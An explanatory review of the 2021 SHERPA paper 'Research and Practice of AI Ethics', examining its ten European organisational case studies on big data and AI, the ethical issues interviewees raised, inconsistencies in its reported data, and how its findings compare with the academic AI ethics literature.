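# "Research and Practice of AI Ethics" (2021): Ten Case Studies Comparing Academic AI Ethics with Organisational Practice

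## What was the study, and how was it carried out?

*Research and Practice of AI Ethics* compares the academic debate on the ethics of artificial intelligence with what people in 13 European organisations told interviewers about the systems they worked with. The paper appeared in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* in March 2021. Its authors, Mark Ryan, Josephina Antoniou, Laurence Brooks, Tilimbe Jiya, Kevin Macnish and Bernd Stahl, worked at five institutions in the Netherlands, Cyprus and the United Kingdom.

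The authors investigated how organisations perceive ethical concerns about big data and AI, and how they deal with them. They use "big data and AI" to mean large datasets combined with software, often machine learning, that draws predictions or recommendations from them. They defined "ethical" just as broadly, accepting as an ethical issue whatever the literature treats as one rather than starting from an ethical theory. This includes technical faults that can lead to moral harm, such as inaccurate data, which may cause an algorithm that relies on it to discriminate.

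In practice the paper answers only the first half. Near the end, the authors write that they have not addressed what can be done about these problems, or by whom. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021) took up the second half in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, a companion paper that uses the same ten case studies. The two papers' accounts of the shared fieldwork do not agree.

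### Background

The interviews were part of SHERPA, a project on ethics and human rights in "smart information systems", the project's term for AI combined with big data analytics. The EU funded the project through its Horizon 2020 research programme, and Stahl, of De Montfort University in Leicester, coordinated it. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 11 partners from six countries, including universities, companies, civil society groups, standards bodies, ethics committees and arts organisations. Besides the case studies, SHERPA included scenarios of future technology, a large online survey, and proposals for regulation.

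A 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Stahl and colleagues cite this figure, along with the complaint that so many guidelines could confuse the people meant to apply them. They interviewed the organisations in the first months after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law governing the use of personal data, began to apply in May 2018.

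There was much less evidence about ordinary practice. According to Stahl and colleagues, empirical writing on AI ethics tended to focus on high-profile cases or use examples as illustration, which left open how "average organisations" see and handle the ethics of AI. Ryan and colleagues add that policymakers should care because, without comparisons across fields, nobody can tell whether a problem is specific to one industry or occurs everywhere.

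The 2021 paper came late in a series of publications. Each case first came out separately in 2019, at least nine of the ten in the *ORBIT Journal*. *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems* (Macnish, Ryan and Stahl, 2018) had described the shared method in the same journal and included the full protocol. The consortium also collected the cases in a report for the European Commission, *D1.1 Case studies* (Macnish, Ryan and colleagues, 2019), posted online that spring. *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) then used six case studies, apparently from the same set, to discuss the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The journal received the cross-case paper in August 2019 and accepted it in February 2021, more than two years after the interviews.

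Some of the earlier publications disclose more than the later ones. Macnish and colleagues name BASF as the agriculture company and Liander as the energy company, while the companion paper withholds all names on ethical grounds. The 2021 paper discloses even less, and still has "XXX" where the authors masked references to their own work for anonymous review. A reader who wants to trace a quotation has to go back to the individual case articles.

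### Choosing the ten cases

The team at the University of Twente, which led this part of the project, considered sorting cases by technical design or by type of user before choosing fields of application. Brainstorming and a literature review produced 16 candidate fields. Ryan and colleagues say only that the cut to ten reflected the partners' competencies. Macnish and colleagues add that healthcare, education, transport, law enforcement and defence went to the parallel set of scenarios. They also report that no one was willing to take part in the banking case, that a social media organisation agreed to take part and then withdrew, and that energy companies were hard to recruit.

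So the selection of cases reflects access as well as design, and it leaves out several fields where automated decisions seriously affect individuals, including lending and policing. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that warfare, a common topic in the literature, never came up in the interviews because none of the cases involved it.

| Case | Country | Technology | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee monitoring | Cyprus | Internet of Things, data retrieval and interpretation | Two members of a software and interaction design team |
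| 2. Government (a municipality) | Netherlands | Data retrieval, machine learning, dashboards | Project owner |
| 3. Agriculture | Germany | Data retrieval, machine learning, dashboards | Government affairs manager; head of agronomy for digital farming; sustainability assessor |
| 4. Sustainable development (smart cities) | Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Finland | Language processing, data sales, data use, text recognition | One person from each of four organisations, in innovation or digital roles |
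| 5. Science (brain research) | United Kingdom | AI, supercomputing, robotics | Biotechnologist; data scientist; ethicist |
| 6. Health insurance | Germany | Data retrieval, predictive modelling | Lawyer; compliance officer |
| 7. Energy | Netherlands | Smart meters; no AI, limited big data | Two industry experts |
| 8. Communications (telecoms cybersecurity) | Finland | Rule-based machine learning analytics | Four senior security researchers |
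| 9. Retail (customer relations at a telecoms company) | Finland | Rule-based machine learning analytics | Lead for customer-relations AI |
| 10. Manufacturing (supply-chain risk) | Austria | Data retrieval, predictive analytics on social media | Chief executive; marketing officer |

The count of 13 organisations is correct. The smart-city case covers four, one of which is also the municipality in the government case, and the insurance case covers two. In *Ethics of Using Smart City AI and Big Data*, Ryan and Gregory (2019) say they combined four cities' projects because none of the projects they found had enough technology in use to merit its own case study.

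The energy case is an odd fit for a study of AI. "Research and Practice of AI Ethics" describes the company as using no AI and little big data, and the interviews dealt with smart meters that collect consumption figures. Smart meters raise real privacy questions, but the two experts' interviews provide evidence about data collection and little about machine learning. Any statement about "all ten cases" of big data and AI still includes this one.

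### From interviews to 26 issues

Ryan and colleagues chose an interpretive case study design, meaning that they wanted to understand how people in a setting see it rather than measure a population. They write that they sought insights from interviews, not an objective truth about the ethical impact of the technology. The protocol also describes the approach as interpretivist, but its table of anticipated difficulties refers to "a positivist framework" for keeping the cases comparable. These are nearly opposite views of what an interview is for, since positivism treats answers as data that any competent researcher would collect and read in the same way.

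Stahl and colleagues say they collected data from June to December 2018, though the first months seem to have gone mostly on background research, since the partners agreed on the protocol only in mid-August. For each case, a researcher read up on the field and the organisation, then held interviews of 30 to 90 minutes, in person or over Skype. One of the two instruments used to guide the interviews was a schedule of 24 questions, covering the interviewee's role, the type of system, and its inputs, transparency and effects on stakeholders. Little of the schedule concerns remedies. Question 10 is about policies governing the system, and question 15 covers, among other things, whether the people affected have any say in how it operates.

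The other instrument was a checklist of 17 possible ethical issues, which the project leader drew up in advance. It covers:

- privacy, ownership of personal data, security and consent;
- inclusion of stakeholders, trust and power asymmetries;
- discrimination, inequality, fairness and justice;
- autonomy, freedom and loss of employment;
- military or criminal use, sustainability and environmental impact.

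Interviewers used these tools unevenly. Some followed the schedule exactly, while others held an open conversation. The partners never agreed on an interview method, and Macnish and colleagues say the work would have benefited from one. Six of the ten cases had authors with little or no background in social science, who needed training in both interviewing and analysis. The plan also let interviewees correct the draft reports, but most were too busy to reply, and the team went ahead without them. These acknowledged limitations mean that a difference between two cases may come from the interviewer rather than the organisation.

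After transcription, the researchers did a thematic analysis, labelling passages by the issues raised and looking for patterns across the transcripts. They worked in a shared NVivo database and started with labels from the literature, which each author could amend or add to. The group created most of the labels at a two-day meeting in the second week of October. Ryan and colleagues write that their workshop took place after the interviews. If the October meeting was that workshop, the interviews for at least one case were unfinished, because Ryan and Gregory were interviewing in the four cities until November.

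In group discussion, the team expanded the 17 items on the checklist to 26. It dropped two, merging the inclusion of stakeholders into a new item on access to big data and AI, and environmental impact into sustainability. It added eleven: access to big data and AI, accuracy of data, accuracy of recommendations, algorithmic bias, economic issues, human contact, human rights, integrity, ownership of data, responsibility and transparency. A nearby footnote in the paper, however, refers to nine additions and lists human rights twice. Ryan and colleagues describe the 26 items as "inductively derived" from the interviews. That description fits the eleven additions better than the other fifteen, which were on the checklist before the interviews began.

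The authors then sorted the issues into six clusters:

- control of data (privacy, security, informed consent);
- reliability of data (accuracy of data, accuracy of algorithms);
- justice (power asymmetries, justice, discrimination, bias);
- economic issues (economic concerns, sustainability, employment);
- the role of organisations (trust, responsibility);
- human freedoms (autonomy, freedom, human rights).

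The researchers compare this grouping to clustering in data mining, but they did it without an algorithm, by discussing it until they agreed. They acknowledge that other titles and groupings would have worked as well.

As listed, the clusters name only 17 of the 26 issues. Some of the other nine are discussed within a cluster, with transparency under control of data and inequality and access under justice. Others, such as human contact and integrity, are not covered by any cluster. This matters little for the paper's argument, since the clusters exist to make the findings readable, but readers cannot rebuild the full list of 26 from them.

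### Discrepancies in the data

Ryan and colleagues report 22 interviews, but the people in their table add up to 24. Group interviews may explain the difference. Macnish and colleagues mention that some sessions included up to three interviewees, and give the telecommunications case as an example. If the four security researchers in that case were interviewed in two sessions, 24 people would make 22 interviews.

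The larger gap, between 24 and 42 individuals, is harder to explain. The companion paper gives the total of 42 for the same ten cases, as does Stahl (2021) in *Ethical Issues of AI*, a chapter of a book that draws on the SHERPA work. The chapter repeats much of the companion paper's wording, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. Neither paper explains the difference, and neither does the chapter's account of its method or the earlier method article. The consortium's case report is the most likely place for an explanation, but the summary posted with it gives no interview count. Someone could have reversed the digits of 24 when copying the figure, or the table could have left out some interviews. The figure of 24 is safer to use because it is the only one that comes with a role for each person.

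The accounts also differ on who the interviewees were. According to the companion paper, every case had at least two, one with technical expertise and one with managerial or organisational expertise. The table shows only one interviewee each in the government and retail cases. Ryan and colleagues add that the insurance and energy cases had nobody with a technical background, while the employee monitoring, cybersecurity and retail cases had only technologists. Six of the ten cases therefore do not match the companion paper's description. The companion paper is also inconsistent, since Stahl and colleagues later remark that all the interviewees in those last three cases were technology experts without training in ethics.

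"At least two" interviews was most likely the plan. The protocol specifies two or more interviews in one line and a minimum of one in the next, and Macnish and colleagues recall settling on one interview where the interviewee knew both the technical and the ethical side. Ryan and colleagues say they also hoped to interview both technical and ethics experts, but often could not because people were unavailable, organisations would not free up their time, or nobody held such a role.

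Who was interviewed affects the results more than how many people were. "Research and Practice of AI Ethics" reports in how many cases each issue came up, and that number depends on who was asked. The paper raises this problem and partly addresses it, noting that where only technologists were interviewed, the discussion stayed mostly on technical matters, with much less about ethics. If an issue is missing from the retail case, the company may not be concerned about it, or the one person interviewed may not have thought of it.

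Questions 19 to 24 in the question schedule repeat question 13 and questions 15 to 18 almost word for word, which leaves 18 distinct questions. The repetition was already in the project's original protocol. A reporting template in the same document uses question numbers that fit a single list of 24, starting with five background questions the researchers could answer through desk research, such as the organisation's name and sector. Someone may have moved those five into a separate list and then accidentally filled the gap at the end with repeated questions. The repetition probably didn't harm the interviews, but it remained uncorrected through at least two rounds of publication.

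### Whom the cases represent

Ryan and colleagues anticipate the objection that ten cases cannot represent European industry. They do not claim that any case represents its field, or that the interviewees were authorities, individually or collectively. They wanted a wide range of viewpoints from people who work with the technology, and they defend this as "the normal approach that social science often takes". They think the study cannot support generalisations about all uses of big data and AI, but can inform theory and suggest further research.

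This is a sound defence of interpretive research. A security researcher's account of how privacy law changed arguments inside the company is useful whether or not other companies had the same experience. But the defence does not address the conflicting headcounts, and it fits poorly with the practice of counting the cases in which each issue appeared. Those counts describe these ten cases and cannot be used to estimate how common a concern is elsewhere.

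Self-selection may also have biased the sample. Stahl and colleagues concede that the organisations and people willing to take part may have been those already interested in the ethics of AI, and so "ahead of the curve". The selection criteria skewed the sample in the same direction. Ryan and colleagues chose organisations partly for their likelihood of offering interesting insights, and Ryan and Gregory sought out advanced smart-city projects because many of the smaller cities they looked at had little more than plans.

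That is quite different from the average organisation whose views the companion paper found missing from the literature. In their protocol, the researchers had planned to find four kinds of company: those that look for ethical problems and handle them well, those that look and handle them badly, those that look and find none although problems exist, and those that never look. Companies that never look have little reason to spend an hour on an interview about ethics.

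## What ethical problems did the organisations describe?

Ryan and colleagues present their findings in the six clusters and mark most statements with a case number. The number can mean either that an interviewee made the point or only that the researchers thought the case illustrated it. For several cases, the separate 2019 reports quote the interviewees, so readers can tell which is meant. Those reports differ from the cross-case paper in places.

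### Control of data

Privacy came up in all ten cases, but interviewees disagreed about whether it was a problem for them. Some in the smart-city case said it was not, because their data contained no personal information. This was true of two of the four projects Ryan and Gregory describe, Copenhagen's data exchange and a Hamburg scheme that used data from objects such as lamp posts. Helsinki's chatbot, however, required anyone who wanted a parking permit to give their name, contact details and car registration number.

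At the Cypriot employee-monitoring firm, Ryan and colleagues found confusion between anonymised data, which nobody can trace to a person, and pseudonymised data, which someone with extra information can. The GDPR covers pseudonymised data but not truly anonymous data, so a firm that confuses the two could wrongly conclude that its staff records fall outside the law. Ryan and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

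Interviewees also commonly thought that people who consent to the use of their data give up some of their right to privacy. Consent permits a use that might otherwise be an intrusion, but only the use the person agreed to. Ryan and colleagues add that individuals seldom have the legal help that companies have when signing contracts, and may agree to terms they have not read or understood.

*Ethical Reflections of Human Brain Research and Smart Information Systems* (Jiya, 2019) describes the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU programme that began in 2013 and employed more than 800 people. One of its platforms lets researchers analyse clinical data from many hospitals. An interviewee who worked on ethics and data governance said that full anonymisation would probably make the data useless, but that richer data increase the risk that someone will identify a patient. Protecting privacy also brought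 unplanned costs, because not everyone had budgeted for large encrypted servers in 2012.

Consent was even less clear. According to Ryan and colleagues, an interviewee acknowledged that some data may have been shared without the permission or knowledge of the people who contributed it. In Jiya's account, the interviewee, a technical manager, assumed "implied consent" because the researchers who produced the data had chosen to help prepare it for sharing. The manager's doubt was about people whom a colleague had linked to a dataset by sharing it. Jiya calls these people "data subjects", which normally means the people the data describe, so the passage is ambiguous and is only weak evidence that the project used patients' data without their knowledge.

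Ryan and colleagues also overstate a point about transparency in the cross-case paper. They write that many of those interviewed in this case did not know where their data or algorithms came from. Only three people were interviewed, and in Jiya's report one of them said this about the project's researchers in general, blaming the use of open-source material. If that interviewee was right, the project was opaque to its own staff, which is hard to reconcile with the cross-case paper's description of it as transparent to insiders and opaque to outsiders.

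### Consent in the health-insurance case

*Insurance, Smart Information Systems and Ethics* (Kancevičienė, 2019) describes two organisations, and the cross-case paper does not always distinguish between them. One is among Germany's largest private health insurers. The other is a data centre that receives payment data from health insurers and analyses them for insurers, hospitals, government and universities. The evidence on each organisation comes from one telephone interview. The interviews lasted 22 and 23 minutes, less than the half-hour minimum that Ryan and colleagues report.

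The insurer uses its own software to look for fraud. Each claim includes the prescribed medicine and the location of the pharmacy. The software flags patterns it classifies as abnormal, such as medicine bought at many pharmacies, and an employee then examines the flagged claims and makes the final decision. The interviewee, the insurer's head of operating services, acknowledged that an honest customer might use many pharmacies while travelling around Germany. A data entry mistake could also make a valid claim look fraudulent.

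The insurer does not ask customers for specific consent to this check, and the interviewee said that the customer "perhaps does not know" about it. The interviewee saw no problem with this because the insurer followed German and EU data protection law. Ryan and colleagues accept that the law allows fraud detection without consent. Kancevičienė notes, however, that customers have a legal right to information about how a company uses their personal data. This insurer explains its system only in general terms and does not disclose what makes a claim suspicious. Customers who do not know about the check cannot know that an unusual but innocent pattern might count against them.

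The data centre asks the insurers, rather than the people they insure, for permission for every new use of its data. It sends them requests each month, for example when a university wants data for research. "It's their data", the interviewee said. Insured people who want to know what happens to their information can read their insurer's privacy statement. The interviewee thought that the data centre was responsible to the insurers, and that it was the insurers' job to inform the people they cover.

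Both the case report and the cross-case paper call this "informed consent", which stretches the term. Informed consent normally comes from the person a decision affects, but here the permission comes from a client, the insurer. The arrangement also depends on insurers keeping their customers informed. The one insurer in the study, a German company, was not confident that its customers knew how it used their data, though nothing in Kancevičienė's report indicates that it supplies this data centre.

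### Reliability of data

Ryan and colleagues distinguish two problems with training data, the examples from which a system learns. The data may give a skewed picture of the world, for instance by reflecting gender bias. There may also be too few examples, as when a well-designed algorithm for predicting a rare disease has data on only a few patients. More data of the same kind might fix the second problem but would only reinforce the first.

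"Research and Practice of AI Ethics" links the gender example to the insurance case and the rare-disease example to brain research. Neither example seems to come from an interviewee. Kancevičienė lists bias and discrimination among the issues that the insurance interviewees either did not raise or did not consider significant. In the brain research case, Jiya's interviewees mentioned biased input data in general and "neuro-diverse people" whom the project's datasets might miss.

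Interviewees described more mundane data problems from their own work. In *Agricultural SIS and Ethics* (2019), Ryan reports on BASF's farm management software, called Maglis in SHERPA's *How Data may Improve Farming*. It predicts crop growth and recognises plant diseases from photographs. Some farmers had kept poor records, some took blurred pictures, and some did not want to disclose how much land they had set aside for environmental schemes. Weather data from other companies might not reflect the conditions in a particular field. The image collection held hundreds of thousands of photographs, but the software could not recognise a banana leaf, as any agronomist would, unless it had been trained on one. A member of the technical team blamed errors on poor or missing data rather than on the algorithms, but as someone who builds them, this person may have been inclined to defend them.

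In the government case, Amsterdam was building a map to show how crowded different parts of the city were. Ryan (2019), in *Ethics of Public Use of AI and Big Data*, reports that the team had only a few months of past data and little information about quieter areas. The map could also mislead users because it initially compared each busy spot with its own usual level at that hour, so Dam Square could appear moderately busy while packed with people. Residents might understand this, but a tourist who did not know what the numbers meant would probably misread them, even if the data were accurate.

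Such errors matter more when the people affected can't notice them. A farmer who sees that the software has the wrong growth stage for a crop can correct it, but an insured person whose claim looks abnormal may not know that software has examined it. Ryan and colleagues say unreliable data could also do harm in employee monitoring, brain research and cybersecurity, but they describe no actual harm in these areas.

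### Justice

In the section on justice, Ryan and colleagues write that interviewees in the scientific-research case were acutely aware of the potential for discrimination, but they mislabel it as case 10, the Austrian supply-chain firm, instead of case 5. Jiya's report on the Human Brain Project confirms that the description belongs to case 5, because one interviewee worried about unrepresentative data and about a divide between researchers with the resources to use the platforms and those without.

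Ryan and colleagues conclude from the agriculture case that there is a power imbalance between farmers and companies. A BASF interviewee described an imbalance between farmers and the supermarkets and food producers that press them for cheaper, quicker and more varied produce, and presented BASF's software as a way to ease that pressure. The complaints about agricultural technology companies, such as John Deere's rules against farmers repairing their own machinery, come from the literature that Ryan reviewed. All three BASF interviewees said that farmers own their data and can take them to another supplier. The study included no farmers, so it lacks their account of how easy this is in practice.

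Ryan and colleagues suggest that subsistence farmers in developing countries might benefit less from AI than large agribusinesses. Interviewees at BASF stressed instead that a free tool could bring advice to farmers who could never afford an agronomist. Both could be true, especially as the company hoped to charge for the software later.

In the cities, the interviewees worried about what contractors might do with public data. Amsterdam tried to secure ownership of any data collected in public space, which it called data sovereignty. But its position was weaker when it needed companies' data. Ryan reports that a bank's lawyers blocked a data-sharing agreement for the crowding project, and that some telecoms companies would not even discuss one. In Copenhagen, only Hitachi, the city's technology partner, controlled the data once suppliers had published them on the exchange. The Deutsche Telekom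 manager whom Ryan and Gregory interviewed about Hamburg said that a city should "own and reign over the data, not a company".

SHERPA's *How Data is used in Smart Cities* concludes that municipal projects concentrated on their effects on most citizens rather than on marginalised groups. The Helsinki interviewee did imagine using predictive algorithms to help people at risk of falling into poverty, but thought it would be unethical for the state to intervene in people's lives based on their data without their consent.

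### Economic issues

BASF's interviewees said that farmers would reject software that did not pay, whatever its other merits. Ryan and colleagues conclude that whoever pays for the software will resist ethical guidelines that are not economically viable. This general claim is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence, which is one company's view of its customers. A legal requirement can also give an ethical feature commercial value it would otherwise lack. According to Ryan's report, no customer had asked for the software's sustainability features, but farmers accepted them more readily once they learned that the features could help them comply with regulations.

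The conflict between public and commercial aims was sharpest in Copenhagen. The City Data Exchange, a marketplace where public bodies and companies could buy and sell data, ran from 2013 to 2017 and attracted few transactions. Buyers wanted very specific data, particularly on how people moved, and many companies feared that sharing data would help their competitors. According to the cross-case paper, the municipality focused on value for citizens and its partner on profit, and the partner would have ended the unprofitable project earlier. Ryan and colleagues connect this with a fear in the literature that private interests will distort public decisions.

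Ryan and Gregory's fuller account suggests the opposite. Public funding kept Hitachi in a failing project. The interviewee, who worked for the city, said it "forced them to continue the project beyond what they would normally do". It is doubtful that this served citizens. The exchange was also meant mainly to help business in the region, and involved citizens very little. The interviewee concluded that public innovation should build on "experience and not expectations".

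The same interviewee had said that the project had no ethical impact because it was a technical solution to a technical problem. It was the researchers who classified the tension between public value and profit as an ethical issue.

On jobs, the cases differed:

- **Agriculture:** BASF's interviewees said the software complemented agronomists because it was not advanced enough to replace them. Ryan and colleagues point out that they did not say what would happen once it was. A free tool also reduces what farmers need to spend on human advice.
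- **City services:** Helsinki's chatbot took over routine questions about parking permits so that staff could do work that needed more human attention. The interviewee said that jobs were safe because these were public-sector posts, so the protection came from the employer and would not carry over to a private call centre with the same chatbot.
- **Health insurance:** Ryan and colleagues report that the fraud software was designed to replace the people who worked on fraud cases. In Kancevičienė's account, the software narrows down the claims that employees must inspect, and a human still decides. The insurer planned to extend the software to its contracts department and would need fewer people in both areas.

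All three accounts came from people who ran or promoted the systems. The study has no testimony from the agronomists, service staff or fraud investigators.

The two Finnish telecoms companies, studied in the retail and cybersecurity cases, were also concerned about competition. According to Ryan and colleagues, the companies worried that competitors outside the EU could train better systems on more data, because European privacy law did not restrict them in the same way.

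### The role of organisations

Trust came up in seven cases and responsibility in five. The seven trust cases involved rather different relationships. The insurance data centre cared most about being trusted by its client insurers and less about being trusted by insured people. Helsinki's interviewee meant citizens' trust in their city. BASF's difficulty was that many farmers still trusted a human agronomist more than software. The retail interviewee worried that fake mobile phone base stations could undermine people's trust in the network.

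Some claims about trust are also second-hand. Ryan and colleagues write that health insurers trusted the system's decisions when they could give feedback on the use of their data. The evidence for this in Kancevičienė's report is what the data centre's interviewee said about the centre's clients. The one insurer in the case spoke only about its own fraud software.

Several organisations thought their responsibility ended where another organisation's began. Copenhagen's data exchange made its suppliers sign an agreement to comply with the GDPR, and the insurance data centre left it to insurers to inform their customers. This division of responsibility may be legally sound, but it works only if the other party does its share. The smart-city interviewee in Amsterdam, by contrast, thought the municipality itself had a duty to make sure its algorithms worked.

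If BASF's agricultural software recommends the wrong treatment and a farmer loses a crop, the company might be liable, or the farmer might share the responsibility by having agreed to the terms of use. Ryan could not establish which applied. One interviewee played down the risk, saying that the damage a weeding robot could do in a single day would be "nearly negligible" because someone would soon notice it. This reasoning does not apply to advice whose effects appear only at harvest.

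### Human freedoms

The findings on human freedoms come from one company, the Austrian supply-chain start-up. According to SHERPA's *How Social Media Data is Used to Predict Risk*, the firm analyses social media posts from around the world, in English and other languages, to warn companies early about strikes and unrest that could delay deliveries. It also sells predictions to other industries, and Jiya's *Ethical Implications of Predictive Risk Intelligence* lists insurance, finance and sustainability.

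A warning of unrest that helps a logistics company reroute its goods could also help an employer break a strike or a government suppress a protest. In response, the firm would not give any single party exclusive access to its data on unrest unless the purpose was to reduce the risk of suppression or to protect human rights. This prevents one buyer from keeping the information from everyone else, but the rule, as quoted by Ryan and colleagues, does not bar non-exclusive sales to repressive buyers, including governments. The firm may have had other rules against such sales, but the cross-case paper mentions none.

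The interviewee said that human rights were an integral part of the firm's ethics framework, and that the firm had to incorporate them to receive public funding from the Austrian government. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the framework "definitively stemmed" from regulatory and funding requirements, and take this as support for top-down approaches to AI ethics. The funding condition seems to have produced a written commitment, but they do not report whether that commitment ever led the firm to refuse a customer, which would be better evidence that the approach works. They also write that the company shows how big data and AI can help prevent human rights abuses, but give no example of an abuse it prevented.

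This cluster also includes autonomy and freedom, but its findings section covers only human rights. The employee-monitoring case would have been an obvious place to discuss them, since constant monitoring can change how people behave at work. However, the two interviewees in that case designed the software, and the study includes no monitored employees.

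## How closely did their concerns match the academic debate?

Ryan and colleagues summarised the academic debate so that they could compare the interviews with it. Their review reflects what the six authors knew of the field, and they write that it "does not claim comprehensive coverage". It is not a systematic literature review, which would explain how they searched for and selected publications so that others could repeat the work.

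### Three time horizons

The authors sorted the issues they found into three classes, according to how long each issue is likely to take to address.

| Class | Definition | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Issues that people can expect to address in systems already in use or development | Privacy, transparency, reliability, bias |
| Medium-term | Issues that typically arise when AI becomes part of larger social systems | Justice, power, jobs, autonomy, trust, responsibility |
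| Long-term | Issues about the fundamental nature of reality, society or humanity | Superintelligence, the moral status of machines, human enhancement |

The classes do not show when the harm occurs. For example, predictive policing that targets minority neighbourhoods can harm people today, but the paper classes it as medium-term because the problem lies in how society uses the software as well as in the software itself.

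Only the short-term definition mentions how soon anyone could solve a problem. The medium-term class depends on where a problem comes from, and the long-term class on what it is about. The classes also overlap, since Ryan and colleagues discuss privacy, transparency and discrimination under both short-term and medium-term issues. They accept that some issues will not fit into one class, and offer the scheme as a heuristic.

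In *Ethical Issues of AI*, Stahl uses nearly the same three groups, but names them after their subject: machine learning, living in a digital world, and "metaphysical issues". He suggests that they could also be ordered by "temporal proximity and urgency", which is a different ordering because an urgent problem can still take decades to solve.

### Where the cases and the literature agreed

Ryan and colleagues report that the issues in the cases closely matched those in the literature. Besides privacy, the issues they found in both include accuracy, reliability, economic and power imbalances, justice, employment, discrimination, autonomy and human rights.

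Privacy was the only issue to appear in all ten cases, yet interviewees did not consider it especially difficult, because they thought they could deal with it under the GDPR. In the government and cybersecurity cases, they acknowledged a problem but said they were handling it. Interviewees in the employee-monitoring and retail cases said the GDPR had made people more aware of privacy, and those in the cybersecurity case said it had given more weight to arguments for protecting privacy.

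"Manageable" here means that an organisation can meet its legal duties. The people whose data it uses may disagree, as customers of the German health insurer might if they learned how it checked their claims for fraud.

The literature also contains objections to the GDPR that no interviewee raised. Ryan and colleagues cite Wallace and Castro, who argued in 2018 that manual reviews of algorithmic decisions could raise companies' costs, that a right to explanation could make AI less accurate, and that a right to erasure could damage AI systems.

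The overall agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers' checklist and the labels taken from the literature made agreement likely. Ryan and colleagues also say they wrote their account of the literature to help understand their findings, and they point out that the occupations most at risk from automation match three of their case studies. A literature review by people who had not seen the interviews would have been a stricter test.

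### Where they differed

Interviewees often raised three issues that, according to Ryan and colleagues, had received less attention in the literature: access to big data and AI, trust, and power asymmetries. They raised employment, autonomy, and criminal or malicious use far less often than the researchers had expected from the literature.

The text of the paper gives the number of cases for only four issues: privacy, trust, responsibility and sustainability. Sustainability came up in two cases, agriculture and smart cities. A chart covers the rest. The paper refers to a Table 3, which the published article does not contain.

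The larger problem is that "Research and Practice of AI Ethics" has no counts from the literature, so it compares the number of cases that raised a concern with its authors' impression of what academics write about. It also sets no threshold for a match. Responsibility came up in only half the cases, and the paper treats this as "confirming the importance" that the literature gives it.

Their impression is doubtful for at least two of the three supposedly neglected issues. Their own review discusses power at length, including the concentration of knowledge in a few corporations and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. Later, they call trust a key term in AI ethics and note its prominence in the work of the EU's expert group on AI. *Report on Ethical Tensions and Social Impacts* (Ryan, Brey and colleagues, 2019), another SHERPA publication, lists 24 key issues from the literature,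 including access, trust and power asymmetries.

Autonomy, criminal use and loss of employment came up less often than the other issues. All three were on the interviewers' checklist, so a lack of prompting probably doesn't explain this, at least where interviewers used the checklist. A better explanation is that most of the interviewees were not the people whose jobs or freedom were at stake.

Ryan and colleagues offer two further reasons why an organisation might not mention a problem. It may take some conditions for granted, such as intellectual property law, which affects justice but is largely beyond a single company's power to change. It may also fail to notice the problem. Discrimination is easy to recognise when a recruitment system rejects women, but much harder when a medical imaging system works less well for people with a particular genetic profile. If organisations overlook the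 less obvious kinds of discrimination, researchers who interview their staff will underestimate how much there is.

### The same words with different meanings

Ryan and colleagues write that stakeholders interpreted many of the issues "in similar ways", but on the next page they write that "there are often important differences in interpretation". Their examples support the second statement better.

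The interviewees disagreed about privacy partly because they understood the law differently, especially on consent. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, so an organisation can often lawfully use data without it. Ryan and colleagues warn that relying on the law without knowing such details can give people a false sense of security about their privacy.

Transparency had at least three meanings:

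- **External transparency** concerns whether people outside an organisation understand how it holds and uses their data.
- **Internal transparency** concerns whether the organisation understands its own systems.
- **Deliberate opacity** means that an organisation withholds information on purpose.

An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the insurance and supply-chain cases, staff knew what the data were for but the public did not.

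"Research and Practice of AI Ethics" uses "internal transparency" in two ways. In the findings it means that staff share an understanding of how the organisation uses its data, while in the discussion it means that the organisation understands the algorithms it has developed. An organisation can have the first without the second. For example, everyone at a company may know that its software looks for fraud, but nobody may be able to explain why it flagged a particular claim.

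"Research and Practice of AI Ethics" also changes its explanation of the supply-chain firm's secrecy. It first attributes the secrecy to commercial advantage, and later gives the monitoring of political unrest as an example of work where people see secrecy as necessary. The difference matters because a company that fears its competitors could still show its methods to a regulator in confidence. The retail interviewee, whose company also kept its methods private for commercial reasons, doubted that the public could meaningfully hold the industry to account, and blamed the secrecy, poor public education and the speed of change in the industry.

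Two organisations that both mention transparency may be talking about unrelated problems. So the number of cases in which a word came up shows how widely people used it, but overstates how far they shared a concern.

### Did attention fall as the time horizon grew?

Ryan and colleagues conclude that interviewees' attention to an issue "seems to be correlated" with its time horizon. Short-term issues were the most prominent, followed by medium-term and then long-term issues. They report no statistical correlation.

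The difference between short-term and medium-term issues is not clear-cut. The authors' review classes trust, power asymmetries, employment and autonomy as medium-term issues. Trust came up in seven cases and power asymmetries came up frequently, but employment and autonomy came up much less. The near-absence of long-term issues is a firmer result.

"Research and Practice of AI Ethics" attributes the pattern to what organisations can influence. A company can improve its data security, so it is responsible for doing so and likely to think about it. It has less control over unemployment or social justice, and almost none over how the world deals with superintelligence.

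This is plausible, but the result also follows largely from the definitions. Short-term issues are those that people can address in current systems, and the interviews were about current systems, so organisations would naturally talk most about these issues. "Research and Practice of AI Ethics" itself calls the result "not very surprising".

The interviewers also never asked about long-term issues. No interview question and none of the 17 checklist items concerns superintelligence, the moral status of machines or human enhancement. The closest is a question about whether an existing product's effects on stakeholders would be temporary or long-term.

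The lack of a prompt cannot explain every omission, though. The checklist included military use, but warfare never came up. Interviewees could also raise their own issues, but none of the eleven the researchers later added to the list was long-term.

It is also unclear how far this result shows a difference between the organisations and the academics. The interviewees did not mention superintelligence or the moral status of machines, but neither subject is among the 24 key issues that Ryan, Brey and colleagues took from the literature.

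### What experts said when nobody prompted them

Another part of SHERPA allows a partial test of these explanations. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-round survey of experts. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel several times, showing its members a summary of the anonymous answers between rounds, to see whether their views converge.

In the first round, from November 2019 to January 2020, the team asked experts to name the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI or big data, without giving them a list to choose from. According to the report, the team invited 231 experts and 100 agreed to take part, whereas Stahl gives these figures as 250 and 93. Both accounts give 41 usable responses.

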